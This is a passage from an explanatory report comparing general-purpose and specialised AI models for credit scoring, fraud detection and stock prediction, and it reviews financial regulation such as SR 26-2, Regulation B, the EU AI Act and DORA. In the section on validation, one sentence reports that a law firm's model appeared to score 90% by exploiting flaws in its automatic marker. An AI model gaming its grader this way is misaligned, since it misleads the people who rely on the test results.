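A second model that halves every probability would rank the borrowers in the same order, so its AUC would be identical. But a lender that relied on it would set aside only $150,000. A language model can write "5%", but that doesn't mean one in twenty such borrowers will default.

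### Language models against decision trees

Lenders often use gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM, a popular version of this method, on about 317,000 loans from the US platform LendingClub. They gave three small general-purpose models the same 21 facts about each borrower, but no past loans to learn from. LightGBM's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen2.5 7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, which was lower than LightGBM alone.

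The general models' explanations were also unreliable, which matters for lenders that must tell borrowers why they were refused. According to Gemma's explanations, high debt relative to income made repayment less likely, but at high levels of debt, its predicted likelihood of repayment rose as debt increased.

A newer general-purpose model given some examples came closer to matching a specialised model but still performed worse. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning turned off, twelve labelled examples and 23 facts about each of 2,000 credit card customers. Its AUC was 0.72. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.79 after training on 24,000 customers. Claude's AUC reached 0.78 when the prompt included the forest's probability, but adding Claude's answers to the forest's data didn't improve the forest's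 predictions.

Claude caught 47% of the defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%, but it also flagged 20% of customers as likely defaulters, compared with the forest's 12%. A lender can get a similar effect by giving defaults more weight when training the forest. This weighting raised the forest's F1 score to 0.54 on a larger group of customers, about the same as Claude's best score of 0.53.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 without tools to find the cause of such failures. Claude could read tables well enough that it usually found and copied the right answer when the researchers put it in one of up to 60 columns. Shorter numbers and smaller batches made no difference. The problem was the number of columns Claude had to combine. When the researchers mixed the original columns at random to make tables of different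 widths, Claude was the only one of nine methods that became less accurate as the tables grew wider. With about 16 columns or more, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Both credit tables had more columns than that, yet the language models beat chance on them. One likely reason is that a language model can use the meaning of a column name such as "interest rate", which a random mixture of columns lacks. Claude with tools is also a different case, because it could write a program that trains LightGBM on the lender's loans. Claude would then replace some of a data scientist's work, but LightGBM's decision trees would still make the predictions.

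### A general model for tables

A different kind of general model may be more likely to replace decision trees. TabPFN-3 works only with tables, and its developers pretrained it on a large and varied collection of them, many synthetic. A lender supplies its past loans as examples in the input, and the model predicts new cases without any change to its weights. It is general in the sense that it wasn't built for credit, but it can't read documents such as loan agreements.

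*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the gradient-boosted trees. Its lead shrank from 0.023 with 750 records (0.700 against 0.677) to 0.009 with 30,000 (0.763 against 0.754). A bank launching a new kind of loan would therefore benefit more from TabPFN-3 than one with decades of records.

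TabPFN-3's calibration was worse than its ranking. It underestimated the default rate on all 14 sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. In the example above, a true rate of 6.42% instead of 5% would raise the loss from $300,000 to about $385,000. CatBoost tended to overestimate the default rate, by 1.27 points on average. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, was off by only 0.08 points. A lender can correct a consistent error by adjusting the probabilities to match recent loans, so TabPFN-3's underestimates don't rule it out. But AUC measures only ranking, so it isn't enough on its own for choosing a model.

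### Models trained on payment histories

A table reduces years of transactions to a few summary figures, such as average monthly spending. Several financial companies now train models on the transactions themselves, much as others train language models on text.

The most informative example comes from the digital bank Nubank. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) introduces nuFormer, a model with 330 million weights that learns to predict the next token in a customer's payment history. Each payment consists of special tokens for its date and size, followed by its description. This takes about 14 tokens per payment, compared with about 55 as ordinary text, so the model can process a much longer history. The team then trained nuFormer together with a second network that processes 291 standard facts about the customer, including credit bureau scores.

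The task was to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. nuFormer, trained on 203 million records, had an AUC 1.25% higher than that of Nubank's existing LightGBM model, which used only the standard facts. Nubank doesn't publish either AUC, but if the old one were 0.80, the new one would be 0.81. The bank says this improvement is three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade, and that it now uses nuFormer for more than 100 million customers.

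Nubank also ran a smaller test, on 10 million records, with general language models in place of its own. The table shows how far each version's AUC fell below the standard nuFormer's.

| Version | Payments it could see | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| nuFormer with a shorter history | 28 | −0.36% |
| Payments as text, trained from scratch | 31 | −0.37% |
| Payments as text, Qwen3 0.6B | 24 | −0.41% |
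| Payments as text, Qwen3 4B | 24 | −0.43% |
| Payments as text, trained from scratch | 20 | −0.54% |
| Standard facts only | – | −0.96% |
| Payments only | 81 | −2.83% |

Qwen's general knowledge seems to have added little. Its two versions did about as well as expected of a text model trained from scratch that could see 24 payments. Their main handicap was that text takes up so much room, which left space for fewer payments than the 81 the standard nuFormer could see. The last row is a warning to specialists too, because a model that saw only the payments did much worse than one that saw only the standard facts.

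Revolut reports larger gains. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers, including payments, trades and app use. Compared with models built for each task, the largest version raised the AUC for credit scoring by 12.4% and caught 65% more fraud, with a smaller share of false alarms among its alerts. These gains aren't comparable with Nubank's because the strength of the older models is unknown.

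Pretraining on everything accounts for only part of Revolut's improvement. The medium-sized version's AUC on credit scoring was 10.1% above the older model's, but only 1.6% above that of an identical network trained from scratch on the credit task:

1.101 / 1.016 ≈ 1.084

The network trained from scratch was already about 8.4% better than the older model. Most of the gain probably came from using detailed records with a suitable design.

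Using a general text model to process the written descriptions in customers' records raised the AUC for credit scoring by a further 2.8%, but made product recommendations 6.4% worse. PRAGMA performed badly at detecting money laundering, scoring 47.1% below the existing system. It processes each customer separately, whereas the existing system also used links between customers, which often reveal laundering.

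Visa has published work on two payment models. *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22% improvement over the company's production model on a measure of unusual transactions, and better accuracy and speed than fine-tuned language models. Merchant codes and amounts contain little language, so language skills are of little help. The network in *TREASURE* (2025) has only three layers, which keeps it fast enough to check a payment as it happens. Visa trained the model on six billion card transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow. Stripe also has a payment model, but Visa's researchers call the public information about such efforts vague or incomplete.

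All these companies tested their own models on private data, mostly against their own older systems. Outsiders can't check the results, but Nubank and Visa have a strong incentive to get them right because bad loans and missed fraud cost them money.

### Predicting share prices from company reports

In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how a company's shares will react to its quarterly report. Eight general and five finance-specialised models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, scored the managers' discussion of results in 45,964 US reports filed between 2001 and 2024, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers compared these scores with each share's return, minus the market's return, on the day of the report and on the next trading day. Reports filed after the market closed counted towards the following day.

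The main measure is rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies without ties, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five companies.

| Company | Rank by model's score | Rank by return | d² |
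|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. The model's top-ranked pick came fourth, and the ordering looks like guesswork. Yet no model in the study averaged as much as 0.10 over the full period. The best was Qwen2.5-14B, a general model, which averaged 0.077 on the day of the report. The square of that is about 0.006, so the model's ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of returns.

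A tiny correlation can still make money if an investor trades on it across enough shares. Shares in the fifth of companies that Qwen2.5-14B scored highest returned 0.76 percentage points more that day than shares in the lowest-scored fifth. But the day's return includes price changes from before the report came out, so an investor trading on the report could not have earned all of it. The next day's return is a better guide for a trader, and the best correlation with it was 0.057, from Qwen3-8B, another general model.

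As a group, the finance models led the general models by 0.006 to 0.013 on the day of the report in the four set-ups that included its text, but had no reliable lead on the next day. The same-day lead may have little to do with finance training, because four of the five finance models started from Qwen, while the general group included weaker Llama and Mistral models. The five general Qwen models and the four finance models made from Qwen both averaged 0.067 when the prompt contained the report and the company's financial figures.

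Results are mixed when specialised models are compared with the general models they were built on. These rank correlations come from tests with both the report and the figures in the prompt. The last pair is only an approximate match, because Llama-Fin was built on Llama 3, the version before the one tested.

| Finance model | General model | Same day, general → finance | Next day, general → finance |
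|---|---|---|---|
| Fino1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.077 → 0.068 | 0.034 → 0.030 |
| Fin-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.056 → 0.058 | 0.028 → 0.029 |
| Fin-o1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.063 → 0.070 | 0.057 → 0.033 |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.063 → 0.072 | 0.057 → 0.038 |
| Llama-Fin-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 → 0.056 | 0.013 → 0.010 |

The finance model did better in four of the five pairs on the first day, but in only one on the next.

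Adding financial figures to the report in the prompt raised the average correlation by 0.009 on the first day and 0.010 on the next, a gain about the size of the finance group's lead. The figures showed how a company ranked on measures such as revenue, profit and debt among those filing on the same day. Adding analysts' forecasts made no difference.

The models also forecast the next quarter's earnings per share, with less success. The strongest ones beat the median analyst 40% to 43% of the time. When the models started from the analysts' average and adjusted it, their forecasts looked more like the analysts' but were less accurate. With this method, only Llama-Fin beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5%.

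Simple methods did worse than the best language models at ranking returns. Counting positive and negative words with a standard financial dictionary gave a same-day correlation of 0.019, and the change in tone since the previous quarter gave 0.026. Ridge regression, which fits a formula to past returns while keeping its weights small, did better. Between 2013 and 2024 it scored 0.071 using the company's figures and analysts' forecasts, and adding the report's text raised this to 0.074. Qwen3-32B scored 0.101 without any training on returns.

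The general model's clear lead over the one fitted to the task may come from information the latter lacked. The regression was fitted only to data from earlier years, while Qwen3 came out in 2025 and was probably trained on text about the whole test period.

### Models that have read about the future

Look-ahead bias occurs when a forecasting test uses information from after the forecast date. A model trained on text about 2020 cannot fairly be tested on forecasting that year. Given a cruise line's report from the start of 2020, it may give the company a low score because its training data covers the pandemic, but investors at the time had no such model.

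Wang and colleagues tried to measure the problem by removing company names, share symbols and dates from the reports. Qwen3-32B's same-day correlation fell only from 0.076 to 0.072, but its next-day correlation fell by more than a quarter, from 0.039 to 0.028. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't depend on recalling what happened to a named company. That seems right for the same-day result. However, a report that mentions lockdowns or a well-known product still reveals a good deal about its date or the company, and the original figures in the text may identify the company.

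Models can memorise data they are supposed to predict. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed all the examples of one category from a dataset and asked Claude to label them. A method that learned only from the prompt could not name the missing category, and the eight ordinary methods all scored zero. Claude was almost perfect on two famous datasets, so it must have seen them already. The public loan records in the credit tests are also old and easy to find. The language models lost to the trees on these tests, even though they may have seen the records before, which would have helped them.

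A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the date of the forecast. Eghbal Rahimikia at Manchester and Felix Drinkall at Oxford have studied specialised models with look-ahead bias in mind. According to the University of Manchester's *Can domain-specific large language models (LLMs) can outperform general-purpose LLMs* (2025), their analysis shows that such models can beat general ones, particularly at forecasting share returns. If only the general models have read about the test period, the bias favours them, which makes a win for the specialised models more convincing.

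Limiting training data by date also creates problems. A fair test of 2013 to 2024 with yearly updates would need twelve models, and the earliest would have far less text to learn from. If one of them forecast badly, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was its lack of knowledge of the future or its weaker general ability. Dates can also be wrong, because publishers sometimes edit a web page years after it first appeared. The method also rules out existing frontier models, which are the ones most investors want to know about.

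### A live test on Spanish shares

Researchers can avoid look-ahead bias with any model if they record its forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), two economists at Spain's securities regulator, did this from April 2025 to January 2026 for *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. At the start of each month, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score all 35 shares in Spain's main index. They then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

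They used three kinds of prompt. The first was a simple request like one a casual investor might make. The second set out a formula with fixed weights for measures such as the price-to-earnings ratio, sales growth and recent news. In the third, a person also checked the model's work and had it correct its mistakes. The table shows averages across the four systems.

| Prompt | Monthly return above the index | Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail it |
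|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Formula | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Formula with human corrections | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from the simple request was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the formula alone, only Gemini and Perplexity produced statistically significant gains. The corrections helped all four systems, which had made some basic errors. One used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus. Low price-to-earnings ratios sometimes counted against a share instead of in its favour. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also found that forecasts improved when they uploaded companies' official filings.

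A gain of 3.04% a month would compound to about 43% a year above the index, which no method could be expected to sustain for long. Ten months is a very short record, and luck could explain much of the gain. Human corrections raised the return without raising the proportion of correct predictions, so the extra profit depended on a few stocks at the top and bottom of the list. Reviewers could also make corrections after trading had begun. They were supposed to use only information from before the month started, but they may have known which way prices were moving.

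The test included no finance-specialised model, so it can't show whether one would have done better. It also can't show how much the general models contributed, because the researchers chose the measures and weights and compared the results only with the index. Anyone considering this approach could run the same formula in a spreadsheet without the language model and see whether the returns are lower.

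## What financial regulation requires of either kind of model

A bank can't choose a model on accuracy alone, because supervisors also expect it to test the model, explain refusals to customers, protect customers' data and keep working if a supplier fails. Most of these duties depend on what the bank uses the model for, so the standards for deciding on loans are roughly the same for a frontier model as for a decision tree. But some duties are much easier to meet with one kind of model than another, and no kind is easiest for all of them.

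A bank's main choices are a frontier model it reaches over the internet, an open-weight model it runs on its own machines, and a small specialised model built for one task. The table lists the most important rules.

| Rules | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model-risk guidance (SR 26-2) | US | Replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) on 17 April 2026; not binding |
| Regulation B, on refusing credit | US | Binding |
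| AI Act duties for high-risk uses, including credit scoring | EU | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU | Binding since 17 January 2025 |
| Model-risk principles (SS1/23) | UK | In effect since May 2024 for banks that set their capital with approved internal models |
| Guidelines on AI risk management | Singapore | Proposed in November 2025 |

### Where US guidance draws the line

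For 15 years, US banks tested their models under SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced it in April. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

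This line doesn't separate general models from specialised ones. The guidance covers a LightGBM credit model and probably a FinBERT classifier that gives each sentence a probability. It leaves out both a frontier model that summarises company filings and an open-weight model that a bank has fine-tuned for the same job. Some models are hard to place. Nubank's nuFormer, for example, learns by predicting the next token, as generative models do, but it outputs the probability that a customer will pay late. A cautious US bank would treat such a model as covered.

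The exclusion gives a bank less relief than it may seem to. SR 26-2 isn't binding, so supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They expect each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls the excluded tools need. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to confront the risks. The accountancy firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI.

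In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order, and tells examiners not to treat it as a separate category of risk. It suggests that controls should be stricter where a failure could do more harm, however sophisticated the model is. A simple program that can start payments may need more supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

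Other countries set the scope differently. The UK's principles define "model" broadly enough to include systems that output words rather than numbers. Singapore's proposed guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents. An international bank that relied on the American footnote would therefore need a second policy for its London and Singapore offices.

### What a bank has to show about a model

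Under SR 26-2, a bank validates a model by assessing its design and data, comparing its outputs with what happened, and continuing to monitor it in use. The agencies also want experts who are independent enough to criticise the model and senior enough to get it changed.

Assessing the design is hardest with a frontier model, because the bank can't see its weights or find out exactly what text the developer trained it on. The agencies accept that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, and suggest that benchmarking a model against others may sometimes be more practical than examining its theory. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because they used suppliers' models.

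An open-weight model is easier to study because the bank can run it repeatedly with the same settings and examine its internal calculations. But developers usually publish the weights without the training data, so a bank that fine-tunes such a model knows what data it added but not what the model was trained on before. The bank has a much fuller record of the data behind a decision tree trained only on its own past loans.

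Because a model may have been trained on public test questions, validators should use private cases or documents newer than the model. Since August 2025, developers that release a new general model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. The summary helps a little, but it won't show whether a particular annual report was included.

A bank that trains its own model is responsible for both its training and its use. It must be able to show where the labels came from, who corrected them and why it chose its method. Even when a bank only customises a supplier's model, the agencies recommend that it document, justify and evaluate the changes. Validators would look for faults in both the labels and the scoring. Many of Bridgewater's first labels were wrong, and a law firm's model appeared to score 90% by exploiting flaws in its automatic marker. A bank that rents a frontier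 model must also answer for the model's errors, but thousands of other customers may notice a fault before the bank does.

### How much a test without errors proves

Suppose a bank wants a model to copy applicants' incomes from their payslips. Its validators check 300 payslips and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is:

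(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A model that misreads one payslip in 100 would therefore pass the test about 5% of the time. So the bank can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut for a test without errors is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

| Payslips checked, no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would mean in 100,000 payslips |
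|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The bank must also choose independent cases. If the payslips came from only 30 employers, and the model either could or couldn't read each employer's layout, the test would contain just 30 independent cases and the limit would be about 10%. Asking the model about the same 30 payslips ten times wouldn't lower that limit, although it would show how consistent the answers are.

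The arithmetic is the same for every kind of model, but a narrow model is easier to sample because it does only one job, such as sorting sentences into three groups. Employees can give a general assistant a new job by typing a different question, and a test on 300 payslips doesn't show how well it explains pension rules. Under SR 26-2, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis of the new use, but with a general assistant, someone first has to notice that the use has changed.

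### Reasons for a refused loan

When a US lender refuses an application, Regulation B requires it to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons must be the ones that affected the decision. The regulation's official commentary suggests identifying them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

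Here is an invented lender with a pass mark of 190 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 55 | −35 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 35 | −10 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Total | 135 | 190 | −55 |

The letter should give high debt compared with income as the first reason and recent late payments as the second. It could add the applicant's short time in her job. It shouldn't mention her credit history, which helped her.

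A scorecard makes this easy because it adds up points for each factor to reach a decision. Gradient-boosted trees need an extra calculation to divide a score among the factors. The result can depend on the method, especially when two factors such as income and debt are closely related, but the lender can repeat and document the calculation.

A language model can write a much more readable refusal letter, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that caused the refusal. Gemma's explanations of its credit predictions, for example, didn't always match how the predictions changed with a borrower's debt. If a letter cites debt, the lender could test that reason by lowering the applicant's debt in the prompt and running the model again. If the result was still a refusal, debt might not have been a main reason, although another problem could be hiding its effect. The lender can run this test on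 a frontier model or an open-weight one, but it is more reliable on an open-weight model if the lender keeps the settings fixed.

A similar test may satisfy European law. In February 2025, the EU's top court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Showing her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

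The safest use of a general model here is probably to let it read the payslips and bank statements, while a scorecard or decision tree makes the decision. The reasons then come from a model the lender can explain. But the general model could misread a $400 monthly debt payment as $4,000, and the letter would then give a precise but false reason.

The OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models when it adopted the new model-risk guidance. The withdrawal didn't change the duty to give reasons, which comes from a binding regulation.

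### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use. The duties for such uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). It doesn't cover chatbots, and since August banks have had to tell customers when they are talking to one.

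The Act puts most of the high-risk duties on the provider, normally the company that developed the system, and fewer on the deployer that uses it. But a firm can become a provider by substantially modifying another company's system or repurposing it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring system and uses it as intended is therefore only a deployer. A bank takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it trains its own scoring model, or if it uses a general chatbot to score applicants and the chatbot's developer didn't intend that use. A system that only detects fraud falls outside this high-risk category, whichever model it uses.

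The provider's duties on training data may favour specialised models. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must document where it came from. A lender can do this for a model trained on its own loans, but it can't describe the billions of web pages behind a frontier model. It is unclear how strictly supervisors will apply these duties to a system built on another company's general model.

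A firm that fine-tunes a general model enough also risks becoming its legal provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so very few banks should reach it.

### When the model changes

A bank validates one version of a model, but the supplier may later replace it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 overnight, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Firms using OpenAI's programming interface could keep the older models. Such interfaces often offer both dated versions and a general name that always leads to the newest version. If a bank uses the general name, its model could change without any action by its staff.

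Choosing a dated version of a model solves only part of the problem, because the supplier will eventually withdraw it, often with only a few months' notice, and can change the safety filters or other software around it in the meantime. The same Kimi model refused 20 questions through one company's service and answered them through another's. Switching to a better model can also break a working system. For example, instructions that helped Claude Haiku 3.5 with arithmetic made Haiku 4.5 worse at it.

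According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework has banks reassess each use after material changes and adapt their testing to models that suppliers update continuously. A bank can keep its 300 payslips, with the correct answers, and test every new version on them. This costs little, but if the bank keeps adjusting its prompts until the model passes, the payslips stop being a fair test and the bank needs new ones.

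An open-weight model gives a bank the most control of any large model, because the bank can keep the file for as long as it likes and nobody else can withdraw it. The model's outputs may still change if the bank upgrades its chips or compresses the weights to save memory, so the bank must also record the hardware and compression settings. The bank must also decide when an old model has become too weak or too easy to attack, a decision that a supplier would otherwise force on it.

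Small specialised models are the easiest to freeze, but a frozen model can become less accurate as conditions change. A credit model trained on loans made during years of low interest rates may underestimate defaults when rates rise. SR 26-2 therefore includes monitoring for changes in products, clients and markets.

The AI Act will also require a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this assessment themselves. Changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment won't count as substantial. This should suit a lender that retrains its own model every quarter by a fixed method, but a lender whose supplier decides what changes and when will find it much harder to plan ahead.

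### Protecting customers' data

When a bank uses a frontier model over the internet, its customers' information leaves its systems. The contract must specify whether the supplier may keep the data or train on it, who can see it and which country the computers are in. Under DORA, contracts for technology services must state where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing the location. A large cloud company can often provide a frontier model in a chosen region, but some firms still won't send their data to one. Confidentiality rules kept Scale AI from testing any closed frontier model on its insurance client's databases.

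Running an open-weight or small model in-house keeps the data inside the firm, which is an advantage for payment records or details of an unannounced merger. Training on that data creates other problems. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract some of the data. That matters if a customer has a right to have her records erased, because a bank can't easily remove them from a model's weights.

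A model trained on every deal team's files may also reveal one client's plans to another client's advisers. For this kind of information, a general model that retrieves only the files each user is allowed to see is safer. The bank could instead train a separate model for each team, though few teams would have enough data.

The OCC's framework also covers data that the system creates. Prompts, answers, logs and the lists of numbers used for search can all contain customer information, so a bank that keeps its model in-house loses much of the benefit if it sends its logs to an outside monitoring service.

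### Depending on a supplier

DORA treats a model reached over the internet as a technology service. A bank in the EU must record the contract in a register and remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. If the service supports an important function, the bank must also have the right to inspect the supplier and a tested plan for leaving it.

A sensible plan for a frontier model would name a second general model and include regular tests of the whole system with it. Prompts and data connections are fairly easy to move to another model, but the results may differ. An open-weight model reduces dependence on a supplier, although a bank that runs it on rented cloud computers still has one. The bank may also have nobody it can require to fix a fault in the model. A bank that runs a small classifier on its own machines relies on the fewest outsiders, but it may have only one employee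 who understands the classifier.

Supervisors also worry about many banks relying on the same few companies. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of banks in the EU and neighbouring countries use AI, up 26 percentage points from 2023, and warns of dependence on a few technology providers. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical enough to supervise directly. The list included Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

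US regulators have started to treat AI suppliers in a similar way. In a November 2025 request for comments, the OCC (2025) listed AI and cloud computing among the essential services that support banks' core functions. The OCC and three other agencies have since proposed new guidance on managing suppliers that puts less emphasis on standard procedures. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking work. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still applies.

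Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including the Qwen model that Bridgewater trained. A bank that runs such a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, but it may still have to explain the choice. It could start from an American open-weight model such as Inkling 2 Small instead.

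### Human review and responsibility

A bank cannot pass its legal responsibility to a model. In the UK, named senior managers are personally accountable for their parts of a firm, and the model-risk principles require a bank to make one of them responsible for its model-risk framework. The OCC's framework suggests that each bank identify accountable executives and an owner for every use of AI.

The OCC distinguishes between having a person approve a model's output before it takes effect and having a person monitor the model and step in when needed. Either way, the person needs enough time to check the output. A reviewer who must approve 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She will probably accept most of the model's recommendations, especially if they come with fluent explanations. The EU's top court ruled in December 2023 that a credit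 score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Adding a human review at the end doesn't necessarily change the score's legal status.

If a small specialised model's probabilities match real outcomes, the bank can limit human review to cases near the pass mark. A language model's stated confidence is less reliable, so the bank may need to review a random sample as well. But a general model can show the reviewer the sentence or table it relied on, while a credit score is only a number. For reading documents, I expect the linked source to be more useful than the score.

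### What supervisors have found so far

By the end of 2025, some US banks were using sophisticated AI models to improve lending decisions and detect fraud as it happened, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). By June 2026, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, Anand and colleagues found that regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious failure.

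State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the regulators' national association published questions, lists of documents and risk levels that examiners can use when inspecting AI. So a small bank outside the main audience for SR 26-2 may still have to answer detailed questions about its chatbot.

Politicians disagree with the regulators about whether this is enough. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to control agentic AI more closely. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In Britain, a parliamentary committee warned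 in January 2026 that the authorities' "wait and see" approach could expose consumers to serious harm, and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

Supervisors have published much more about the questions they are asking than about what they have found. They haven't released error rates for banks' general-purpose models or compared those models with specialised ones, so their public statements are weak evidence about which kind is safer.

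In July 2025, Earnest, a student lender that used a specialised AI underwriting model, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general of Massachusetts. She alleged that it had failed to test the model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. The claims rested on existing consumer protection and lending laws, which would apply equally to a lender that used a general-purpose model for the same decisions.

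## What each option costs and how soon it goes out of date

A firm that trains a specialised model pays most of the cost upfront, while a firm that rents a general model pays a small amount for each task. Which is cheaper depends on how many tasks the firm has and how long the trained model stays useful. A better general model may come out before the savings have covered the cost of training.

### What a firm pays before the first task

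Computing is the easiest cost to compare. Developers measure it in GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Yim and colleagues put BloombergGPT at about 1.3 million GPU hours. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* gives much smaller figures for Dragon LLM's five models, which started from existing general-purpose models.

| Model | Method | Chips | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon LLM, 8 billion weights (each of two) | Further training | 32 H100 | 640 |
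| Dragon LLM, 12 billion | Further training | 64 H100 | 3,840 |
| Dragon LLM, 32 billion | Further training | 128 H100 | 9,000 |
| Dragon LLM, 70 billion | Further training | 256 H100 | 10,000 |
| BloombergGPT, 50 billion | From scratch | 512 A100 | 1,300,000 |

Training Dragon LLM's five models took about 24,000 GPU hours in total, less than 2% of BloombergGPT's total, but they ran on H100s, which are faster than the chips used for BloombergGPT. If renting an H100 cost $3 an hour, the largest of the five would cost about $30,000 to train and the smallest less than $2,000. Those figures exclude the computing used to write and filter two million training examples.

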